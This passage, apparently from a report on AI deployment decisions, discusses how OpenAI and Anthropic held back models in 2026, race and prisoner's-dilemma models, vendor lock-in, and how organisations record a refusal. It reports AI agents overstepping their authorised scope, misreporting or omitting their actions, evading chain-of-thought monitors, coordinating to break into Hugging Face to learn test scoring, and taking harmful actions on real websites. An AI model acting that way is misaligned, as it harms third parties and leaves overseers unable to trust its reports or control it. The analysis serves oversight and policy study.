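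A frontier lab's shortage of oversight capacity is partly its own choice, because it can reassign staff from other work, which a clinic with one nurse manager cannot do. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment (making a model act as its developers and users intend), security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

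### Training, internal use and release

A lab decides separately about each stage of a model's life, and different people are exposed to the risk at each one.

- Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A thief who copies them can run the model without the lab's safeguards. Pretraining is the first phase, in which the model learns from a very large body of data.
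- Internal use gives the lab's own staff and automated systems access to the model. The model can then act on company computers and, if it has a connection, on the internet.
- Restricted access gives selected outside organisations the model, or gives the public a version without its most dangerous abilities.
- General release makes the model available to ordinary customers, including some who will try to misuse it.

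A lab that stops one stage can still continue the others. For example, it can refuse to sell a model while its engineers use it every day, or delay training the next model while it sells the current one.

### OpenAI's decisions about Astra

OpenAI made four decisions about its Astra models in less than four months. The first two depended mainly on how dangerous the model's abilities were, while the third depended on how the model behaved.

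| Date in 2026 | Decision | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| August | Slow development and release of Astra | OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking ability |
| 3 September | Release GPT-6 Astra in stages | It did reach the critical level, but OpenAI had added safeguards |
| 28 September | Scrap the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It did worse than its predecessor at staying within its task and reporting what it did |
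| 17 November | Release GPT-6.2 Astra | It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, and OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards |

The August decision followed OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's published policy on which safeguards a model needs before further training, internal use or release. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI acted before it knew whether Astra had reached the Critical level, which is the right order when a mistake could be severe.

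More testing confirmed the worry, and on 1 September OpenAI said that Astra was its first critical model. It released the model two days later, having strengthened its safeguards in the meantime. It had isolated the model more strictly, encrypted saved copies of it and introduced an alignment check that a model must pass before internal use. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got the model first, with paying customers and developers to follow within days. Only a small group of trusted testers would get its most powerful hacking abilities. In the terms used for ordinary adopters, this was a limited deployment that quickly became a nearly full one.

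OpenAI also began monitoring customers' use of the model for signs that it was exceeding its instructions. When the monitor flags an action in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may have to review it, while a task that runs through a developer's own software stops, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Stopping the task looks safer than relying on user review, because paid testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands, though a specific warning should make users more alert than a routine request does. Transformer quotes OpenAI's caution that the monitor may miss misbehaviour and that "harmful actions can occur before it intervenes".

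The evidence on Astra's behaviour was mixed. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). The model often seemed to suspect that the setting was simulated, though it also attacked targets it had described as real. Both results could be correct, since a model can behave better in everyday coding and worse in the situations that matter most. A lab that relied on only one test could easily reach the wrong decision.

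OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within the scope its user had authorised and one on reporting the actions it had taken. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave these results as the reasons for not releasing it.

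Each of these failings makes the other worse. People who leave an agent to work alone depend on its report to find out what it did. If a new model oversteps twice as often as the old one and conceals twice as large a share of those oversteps in its reports, users would face four times as many hidden oversteps. Greater independence adds to the danger because fewer people are watching the work as it happens.

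OpenAI gave up relatively little by not releasing the model. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and still on sale, so customers lost only the difference between the two models. The decision was also closer to waiting than to declining, because OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while it worked on the failings.

Seven weeks later, OpenAI launched a newer Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, and made it available to paying users and developers the same day (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). A test result therefore changed what OpenAI sold and when, but only briefly.

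The later release of GPT-6.2 Astra also makes it harder for outsiders to tell how poor a model's safety results would have to be before OpenAI held it back. According to the safety report that Mowshowitz summarises, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It was also better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Poor reporting was one reason OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, yet it released GPT-6.2 Astra despite a decline in one kind of reporting. The two tests may differ, and the second decline may have been much smaller. GPT-6.2 Astra also had the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker, which is some outside evidence in its favour.

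Mowshowitz thinks that only matching the previous model's scores amounts to a decline, because a more capable model is better at recognising tests and people give it harder work. The objection is a serious one for GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement (the ability to help build better AI), because the same rate of misbehaviour can do more harm in a more capable model.

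### Anthropic's decisions

Anthropic has held back at all four stages. In June 2026 it released a safer version of Mythos, its model with the strongest hacking abilities. Dianne Penn, who manages products for its research division, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release. This is a limited deployment like one that would suit a clinic with too few nurses, except that Anthropic limits what the model will do rather than how many cases it handles.

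By November Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as explaining that the company's misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. These classifiers try to detect when somebody is using a model to cause harm. Anthropic had separately limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

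On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. The pause on general release is a separate decision and lasts until the filters improve, though some news reports described the training delay as a six-week delay to a release.

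The company will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in internal research on making future models more capable. The wait matters because a model can contribute to a more dangerous successor even if it is never released to customers.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that models the pace of AI development, have estimated how much delay these measures would cause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, postponing the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the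 automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

The shorter measure has the larger estimated effect partly because it would apply again to each new model, whereas the training delay happens once. Other research also continues during the training delay and can make the eventual model better. The estimates are medians from a quantitative model with very wide uncertainty, so the comparison between the two measures is more useful than the exact number of days.

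Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is describing how far the delay sets Anthropic back in the race, while the forecasters are describing when dangerous AI will arrive, so both can be right. The delay is mainly meant to give Anthropic time to have better security and alignment in January than in November, which neither figure measures. If Anthropic achieves that, the delay is worthwhile even if it postpones nothing else.

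The condition for ending the delay is weak, however. Amodei said Anthropic could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Outsiders cannot check whether a company is satisfied. A better condition would name the attacks its security must withstand or the alignment scores its next model must reach.

### Why internal use is not abstention

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reports that one of the models that played a key role had never been released. Withholding that model from OpenAI's customers did not protect Hugging Face.

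The evaluation organisation METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI has since deactivated the unreleased model, which is much closer to abstention than declining to sell it would be.

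A hospital that tests a sepsis model without showing clinicians its output can be sure the test changes nobody's care. A lab can be sure its test affects nobody outside only if the test environment is closed. If an agent can reach the internet during a test, it can harm strangers as easily as a commercial product can, so the lab should supervise the test as a deployment.

Anthropic reported similar problems in October. According to *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) mentions another incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package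 to a real public library of Python code.

A company that can stop a model within minutes may still be too late if it takes weeks to learn of a problem. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little damage. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The same delay after a more damaging action would have let the harm spread for two months.

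Restricting internal use can reduce the risk considerably even when monitoring is imperfect. Suppose a lab's staff give agents two million tasks a week, one task in a million leads to a seriously harmful action outside the company, and monitors stop 90% of those actions. One harmful action would then get through about every five weeks. If the lab cut internal use to a tenth, one would get through about once a year. If the next model evaded the monitors better and they stopped only 80%, harmful actions would get through twice as often at either level of use. The figures are invented, but a lab could make the same calculation with its own incident records, provided it looked for the incidents its monitors had missed.

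### Who should decide

Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra but objects to OpenAI making that decision itself. A company earns more by having the best model on the market, and this good decision does not guarantee that OpenAI will make another. Jackson also points out that OpenAI apparently did not tell officials for weeks after its agents accessed Australian government medical data.

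Companies have some advantages because they know their models best and can immediately stop a training run or switch off a model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a leading company can also raise standards elsewhere, because rivals copy good practices to attract recruits and customers. But Amodei does not think voluntary restraint is enough. He wants the US government to be able to block both commercial releases and internal training or use that pose an unacceptable risk to the public.

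Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a lab, are a partial answer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says six METR staff have access similar to employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), the evaluators publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

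Evaluators like these could have made OpenAI's bar easier to understand by comparing the full results for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2. They could also check whether an incident reached the authorities promptly. But their job is to assess and report, so a company can still release a model that worries them. Anthropic compares its METR evaluators to resident bank examiners, but bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, whereas METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it.

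A government could have the power to block a release, which evaluators lack. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and a defined process for blocking models so that officials do not make arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the power to block but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements, because the science of assessing these risks is too immature. He still prefers the government's judgement to that of companies weighing the risks of their own business.

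Government review also has a capacity problem. An agency that cannot tell whether a model's safeguards work is like the nurse manager with the X-ray tool, and its approval could give an unsafe model false legitimacy. In August, while the Trump administration was working on a process for evaluating models before release, Axios reported that companies still did not know who would carry out a review or how long it would take.

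Amodei and Lifland disagree about what a government should control. Amodei prefers to block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland prefers to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. Amodei's rule targets danger more precisely, but someone has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. Officials could probably check a computing limit with less expertise, but this would also slow harmless research.

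Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, wants more than occasional voluntary slowdowns by individual companies. He told Fortune (2026) that the pace should be "predictable" and "verifiable" across frontier labs, and that companies should use the extra time to build serious preventative controls.

One body can have the power to stop a model while another has the power to let it proceed. The company should always be able to stop a model immediately, without permission. The events of 2026 support requiring outside approval before wider use of a model that reaches a critical threshold, because companies have taken weeks to notice incidents and their published results do not show how strict their standards are. That approval would mean little without evaluators who have seen the lab's own evidence.

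### Comparison with an ordinary adopter

A lab has much the same choices as a clinic. It can limit use, wait or decline to deploy. Both need to know which problems their checks catch and what people would use instead of the AI system.

The clinic's calculation for comparing its options does not carry over well to a frontier lab. The clinic could estimate that an undetected error costs roughly $400 on average because it handles many similar messages and most mistakes are small. A lab has to consider rare events for which it has little or no record, such as a large cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights. Multiplying a guessed probability by a guessed loss can produce almost any answer. A threshold that requires certain safeguards before the next stage is cruder, but it leaves less room for a convenient guess. It still depends on honest testing and on somebody being willing to slow down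 when the tests cannot rule out a serious risk.

Some of a lab's mistakes are also permanent. If someone steals a model's weights, the lab cannot recall them, so it needs adequate security before it trains the model. A clinic can cancel its message tool and go back to having nurses write the replies, and this kind of security is mostly its vendor's responsibility.

A lab's decision also affects far more organisations than a single hospital's does. If a rural hospital leaves a sepsis model off, its own patients lose the benefit, but other hospitals can still use the model. If a lab withholds a model, no other organisation can use it, including those that could have done so safely. Releasing it creates oversight work for thousands of organisations that had no part in the decision, many of which have nobody qualified to do that work. A lab could reduce this burden by publishing how often its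 model takes unauthorised actions or misreports its work, in terms customers can use to plan their checks.

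## Withstanding pressure from competitors, customers and vendors

An organisation can conclude that it should not deploy a system and then deploy it anyway because a competitor has. Funders, clients and vendors can also push it to deploy.

### A game between two firms

Two hypothetical firms, A and B, offer the same service. Both could use an AI system that neither has enough staff to oversee. The table shows their profits in arbitrary units, with firm A's profit first.

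| | B abstains | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A abstains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A deploys | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A earns more by deploying than by abstaining, whatever B does. It earns 4 instead of 3 if B abstains, and 2 instead of 1 if B deploys. B is in the same position, so both deploy and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had abstained. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

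Now suppose a firm that deploys without adequate oversight can expect to pay 1.5 in compensation. Deploying then earns 2.5 if the rival abstains and 0.5 if the rival deploys, while abstaining still earns 3 and 1, so abstaining is better whatever the rival does. The same holds for any expected liability above 1, because deploying adds exactly 1 to a firm's profit before compensation in either case.

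Expected liability is the size of the payment multiplied by the chance of having to make it. A 10% chance of paying 15 is an expected liability of 1.5. If half the victims never learn that software was involved, the chance may fall to 5% and the expected liability to 0.75, and both firms will deploy again.

The game is misleading when early deployers fail publicly. Cruise lost its California licence after one accident, and in May 2026 Fortune reported that a Pizza Hut franchisee was claiming $100 million in losses from an AI adoption. Suppose a deployer has a probability p of failing publicly and earning nothing. If its rival abstained, the rival then takes its customers and earns 4. If both deploy, suppose they use the same product and fail together. Against a rival that abstains, deploying earns 4(1−p), which is less than the 3 from abstaining once p exceeds 25%. Against a rival that deploys,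 deploying earns 2(1−p), which is less than the 1+3p from abstaining once p exceeds 20%. Above 25%, a firm should abstain whatever its rival does, even with no liability.

Firms may also face the same choice every year. Suppose each firm abstains until the other deploys, and then deploys permanently. A firm that deploys first earns 4 that year and 2 a year afterwards, instead of 3 every year. Continuing to abstain is worthwhile if the firm values each year's profit at least half as much as the previous year's. But the arrangement works only if each firm can see whether the other has deployed.

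Some adopters have no real competitor. A rural hospital that doesn't use a sepsis model will probably lose few patients to a hospital that does. The game also includes only the firms' profits. If customers would be better off with the system despite its errors, a liability that stops both firms from deploying it could do harm.

### The race between AI developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) formalises this argument for AI developers. It models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

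A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1−e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

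se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If this exceeds 1, the team chooses complete safety. With μ = 1 and maximum enmity, two teams each choose s = 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the risk is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to 60% for five teams and to zero for two.

Knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, the greatest enmity and μ = 2, the risk is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A leading team that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety to stay ahead.

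The result depends heavily on assuming that one team wins everything in a single race. Leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and a lab that comes second can still sell its model. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that every team is equally hostile to every other, and their basic model contains no regulator, customer or court that could punish carelessness. The model explains well why labs might cut corners, but its percentages are not forecasts. It has little relevance to a hospital, which does not lose a race if another hospital adopts a tool first.

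### How rivals enter the labs' safety policies

Anthropic relied on a related argument when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Under the old policy, it would have stopped training a model that passed a threshold unless it could be certain the model was safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in "unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

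The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This goes further than the two-firm game because it implies that a lone pause could hurt the public as well as the company. The argument depends on rivals not slowing down in response, and on Anthropic's research making the world safer than a pause would.

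Anthropic also has a large financial interest in believing this. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, cite an estimate that the company signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that it had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments by November. That interest is a reason to want someone else to judge the argument, though it does not make the argument wrong.

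Two conditional commitments to delay remain. They apply to models that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will match their protections and delay until it can.

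Neither commitment covers a close race in which one rival is careless, the situation in the two-firm game. For other cases, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

The change was smaller than it first appears. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections and added regular reports on overall risk. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a member of Anthropic's staff points out that earlier versions already warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, so the old promise was never unconditional. Even so, breaking it would have embarrassed Anthropic, which gave the promise some force.

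If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements in that area. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to prove that they are.

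Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a careless rival's rate 4. OpenAI could lower its own to 5 but not to 4. If a third lab then released a similar model with safeguards rated 2, OpenAI could go down to 3, so the least careful lab would set the limit. The condition about overall risk should prevent most of this, but it becomes easier to meet as rivals make the world more dangerous, because one more model then adds relatively little risk. "The race to the bottom is speeding up," Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune at the time.

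Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause, because OpenAI's safety advisory group considers the risk from other companies' models when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient.

The April 2025 text still appears to be in force. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was coming. But when OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking ability, its *Path to Astra* still linked to the announcement of the 2025 version. In that version, OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

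### What the labs' own delays show

Both companies slowed down on their own in the second half of 2026, even though a simple reading of the two-firm game would suggest that competition makes restraint impossible.

The delays lasted only weeks, so they are weaker evidence about the effects of a long pause. Rosenbacke and colleagues think a lab that paused alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier. OpenAI says that even its short pause in training put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring also adds about 20% to the computing it needs. A rival that skipped such monitoring could do about a fifth more work with the same computers.

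Circumstances had also changed by the time OpenAI slowed down. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and another incident would have been especially damaging. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slower pace and promised outside evaluators permanent access as a first step, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. This looks more like a repeated game, in which each firm responds to the other, than a single round.

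A written commitment seems to have helped in one case. Axios reports that OpenAI's framework required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. Anthropic had already dropped its comparable requirement but delayed its next model anyway. A company can restrain itself without a written rule, but outsiders then have less to hold it to.

### Pressure on ordinary adopters

The evidence on ordinary adopters shows that they face outside pressure, but not how often it leads them to reverse a decision not to deploy AI. The clearest signs are that the White House has instructed federal agencies to adopt AI faster and that US public agencies have described in interviews how outside organisations influence them.

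Boards and clients can see that a competitor has announced an AI product, but they rarely see whether anyone checks its output. An adopter can respond by telling them what proper checking would cost. The clinic with 1,000 messages a week, for example, has enough nurses to check only 400 AI-drafted replies. At a benefit of $6 a reply, using the tool for all 1,000 messages loses $1,340 a week. If a funder offered $1,500 a week on condition that the clinic did this anyway, the clinic would calculate a gain of $160, but the tool would still lose $1,340. For $1,800 a week, the funder could instead pay for the missing 30 nurse hours, and the tool would produce a real gain of $700.

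Staff can also undermine a refusal by using tools their employer has not approved. Staff at some mission-driven organisations used ChatGPT before any official rollout. Those organisations had not necessarily banned it, so their experience does not show how many people would ignore an official refusal.

Even a little unapproved use can change the comparison between declining a tool and deploying it in a limited way. Suppose the clinic declines its tool, but four nurses each use a public chatbot to write 20 replies a week and send them without a proper check. If 2% of the replies contain an error that matters, 1.6 errors a week reach patients. The same number would reach patients if the clinic used the official tool for 400 replies a week and checked them all.

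At $6 of benefit per reply and $400 of harm per error, the unapproved chatbot use loses $160 a week, so declining is no longer worth zero. Limited deployment loses $140, so it is slightly better than declining if it would end the unapproved use. The chatbot may also make more errors than the official tool because it cannot see patients' records unless a nurse pastes them in, which creates a privacy problem. Before declining, the clinic should survey staff anonymously about what they already use and why.

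### How dependence on a vendor weakens monitoring

An adopter that depends on its vendor has less reason to look for the product's failures. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models this in three steps.

1. The vendor decides how easy its product is to audit and how much to spend on preventing harm.
2. The adopter buys the product if it meets a minimum standard of auditability, and then decides how closely to monitor it.
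3. If harm occurs, better auditability and closer monitoring make it more likely that someone can prove it. With proof, the adopter can recover a share of its loss equal to δ/(1+s), where δ is the share it could recover if switching vendors were free and s is the cost of switching.

When switching is expensive, the adopter gains little from proving that the product failed, so it monitors less. The vendor is then less likely to pay a penalty and spends less on preventing harm. It still meets the minimum standard, so its documents look as good as before. Burnat and Davidson call this "proxy compliance". Their worked example uses invented values:

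| Setting | Adopter's monitoring | Vendor's effort to prevent harm | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| High switching cost (s = 9), no independent audit | 0.03 | 0.23 | 37% |
| Low switching cost (s = 1), no independent audit | 0.10 | 0.33 | 27% |
| Low switching cost, strong independent audit | 0 | 0.60 | 0% |

Monitoring falls to zero in the last row because there is no harm left to find. So when an adopter hardly monitors its vendor, the product may be safe, or the adopter may be unable to leave the vendor.

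The model covers one vendor at one point in time, and nobody has yet fitted it to real data. In the model, monitoring produces evidence only after harm has happened, whereas a nurse who corrects a draft prevents harm, so a clinic that cannot leave its vendor still has good reason to read the drafts. The model applies better to tasks such as audits and checks for declining accuracy, where much of the benefit comes from being able to make the vendor fix the product.

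For many hospitals, the cost of switching vendors is very large, because their predictive models come from their records vendor and few would replace a whole records system over one bad model. An adopter has the most influence before it signs, so it should ask then for a short notice period, the right to take its data elsewhere, and the right to test the product and share the results. It should also keep its old way of doing the work.

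### Remedies that change the payoffs

Liability can be binding, but only if it falls on the firm that decides whether to deploy. The EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in October 2025. The revised Product Liability Directive covers software and does not require proof of fault, but Burnat and Davidson note that claimants must still show a defect, damage and a causal link. The directive also targets defective products, so it puts more pressure on vendors than on an adopter that failed to check the product's output. Liability also has less effect on a firm with little to lose. If one of the two invented firms has assets of only 5, a 10% chance of a claim for 15 has an expected cost to it of 0.5 instead of 1.5, and it will still deploy.

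A buyer's minimum requirements apply to every vendor that wants the contract. A single clinic has little bargaining power, but a group of hospitals or a government department has more. In Burnat and Davidson's model, raising the minimum lowers the chance of harm, but the vendor never does more for auditability than the minimum requires. Buyers should therefore set minimums for what matters to them, such as the error rate on their own cases, instead of asking only for documents.

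Independent audits are the strongest remedy in the model, because they expose the vendor even when its customers aren't monitoring it. But an auditor who depends on the vendor for access or income may add little. The EU's AI Office can legally demand information and evaluate general-purpose models itself. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026) reports that since August the Commission has also been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover.

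The evaluators inside US labs have no such powers. OpenAI's arrangements with them have included conflict-of-interest disclosure and cooling-off periods, which should make the evaluators more independent.

Joint commitments address the race most directly, but the main ones are voluntary. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The deadline implements September's voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. A company that misses it would break a promise to the president, which may harm the company, but would not break the law. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start before there are agreed standards to check against.

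The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is weaker. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it in November. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Google and Meta did not sign, so the call gives OpenAI no assurance that those two competitors will be equally careful.

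OpenAI has since called for stricter, shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. At each agreed threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal leaves open where the first threshold lies and how a lab would pass. OpenAI will also publish a measure of its models' progress so that labs have a common scale. In the race model, sharing information about capability raises the risk, so publishing the measure would be safest alongside enforced limits.

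Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that a lab start by naming the person who can stop a system, stating whether a decision to stop would hold if competitors continued, and publishing how long it takes to build a system and how long to check it. One lab could do this alone, and it would give up little and reveal nothing about capability. No one would have to slow down, but rivals could see more of what the others are doing, which the repeated game requires.

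Conditional promises such as Anthropic's could also help if every lab made them, because each would then have a reason to be careful as long as the others were. But Anthropic's promise to match its rivals depends on all competitors with comparable models being careful, so a single careless lab could release all the others from their promises. Ordinary adopters could make similar agreements on a smaller scale. Neighbouring hospitals, for example, could agree to leave a model off until they have tested it together. Competing firms should take legal advice first, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree.

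## Carrying out and revisiting a decision not to deploy

A clinic that turns down an AI tool despite pressure from funders and vendors can still end up using it, for example if a software update switches it on or a new manager never hears about the decision. For a refusal to last, somebody has to record it, carry it out and state what would change it. Limited evidence suggests that few organisations do this.

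### How AI projects end

Chappidi and Singh searched the AIAAIC Repository, a public database of AI incidents and controversies that had 2,109 entries in October 2025. They found 91 cases in which an organisation had abandoned an AI system. In 77 of them (85%), the organisation had already deployed the system. Organisations abandoned about 5% at the proposal stage and another 5% during a pilot.

The share of all abandoned AI projects that end after deployment may differ from 85%, because the database relies on public information and a system that a company drops in a planning meeting rarely makes the news. Chappidi and Singh also found their cases by searching for words such as "scrapped" and "suspension", so they would have missed a system that disappeared without an announcement.

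To find less public cases, Chappidi and Singh surveyed 28 people who commission, build or monitor AI systems. They described 12 abandoned systems, only one of which had ended at the deployment stage. This nearly reverses the pattern in the more public cases, which shows how much the result depends on where researchers look. Twelve cases from volunteers recruited through professional networks are too few to estimate the true share of abandoned systems that end at deployment.

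Most of the practitioners reported no formal process for deciding whether to go ahead. Five described systems that they thought should have been stopped but that their organisations continued with. One had warned that software for extracting details from leases might invent facts, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first". Nobody independently checked whether the five systems were unfit, so these accounts show only that objections were overruled.

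The closest example of an under-resourced adopter's problem is the case of an Italian algorithm for teachers' job transfers. Chappidi and Singh say it was abandoned because a lack of technical expertise made it impossible to evaluate. An adopter that asks before deployment who will evaluate the system can reach the same conclusion using far fewer resources.

### Who must be able to refuse

The practitioner who warned about the lease software could object but could not stop it. Rosenbacke and colleagues think an organisation should be able to say publicly who can. They wrote mainly about frontier labs, but they would put the same question to a hospital. A proper answer has four parts:

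- a named person who owns the decision, not a committee or a job title
- the date on which the arrangement took effect
- a number that somebody else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after an objection
- a stop that the organisation has used, or tested while an independent observer watched, or an admission that it has done neither

Rosenbacke and colleagues support this proposal with fifty older practices, including the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the factory. The proposal itself is untested, and nobody has compared organisations that meet the four conditions with organisations that don't.

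They also want objections to come before the decision, from someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on approval. An objection filed afterwards shows only that the organisation heard it. A published summary would leave out the objector's name to protect junior staff. That protection is weak in a clinic with six nurses, where everybody knows who objected, so the clinic might also ask a doctor from a neighbouring practice to review the decision.

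A person with the power to refuse can also use it too often. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention surgeons who keep their death rates low by turning away the sickest patients. A manager who refuses every AI tool will similarly avoid AI accidents. The record of a refusal therefore has to include what patients lose as a result, so that a reviewer can judge whether the manager was being careful or just avoiding blame.

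### Putting the decision into practice

The owner should first write down the reasons, the evidence and the estimated loss. The record should also include the product's version number, because a decision not to deploy one version may be wrong for the next.

If the feature comes with software the adopter already uses, someone then has to switch it off. An administrator's settings page is poor proof that this has worked, so it is better to log in as an ordinary nurse and look for the feature, and to check again after every update in case the vendor has turned it back on. If the vendor offers no way to turn the feature off, the adopter has in effect deployed it and should either oversee it or hide it from staff.

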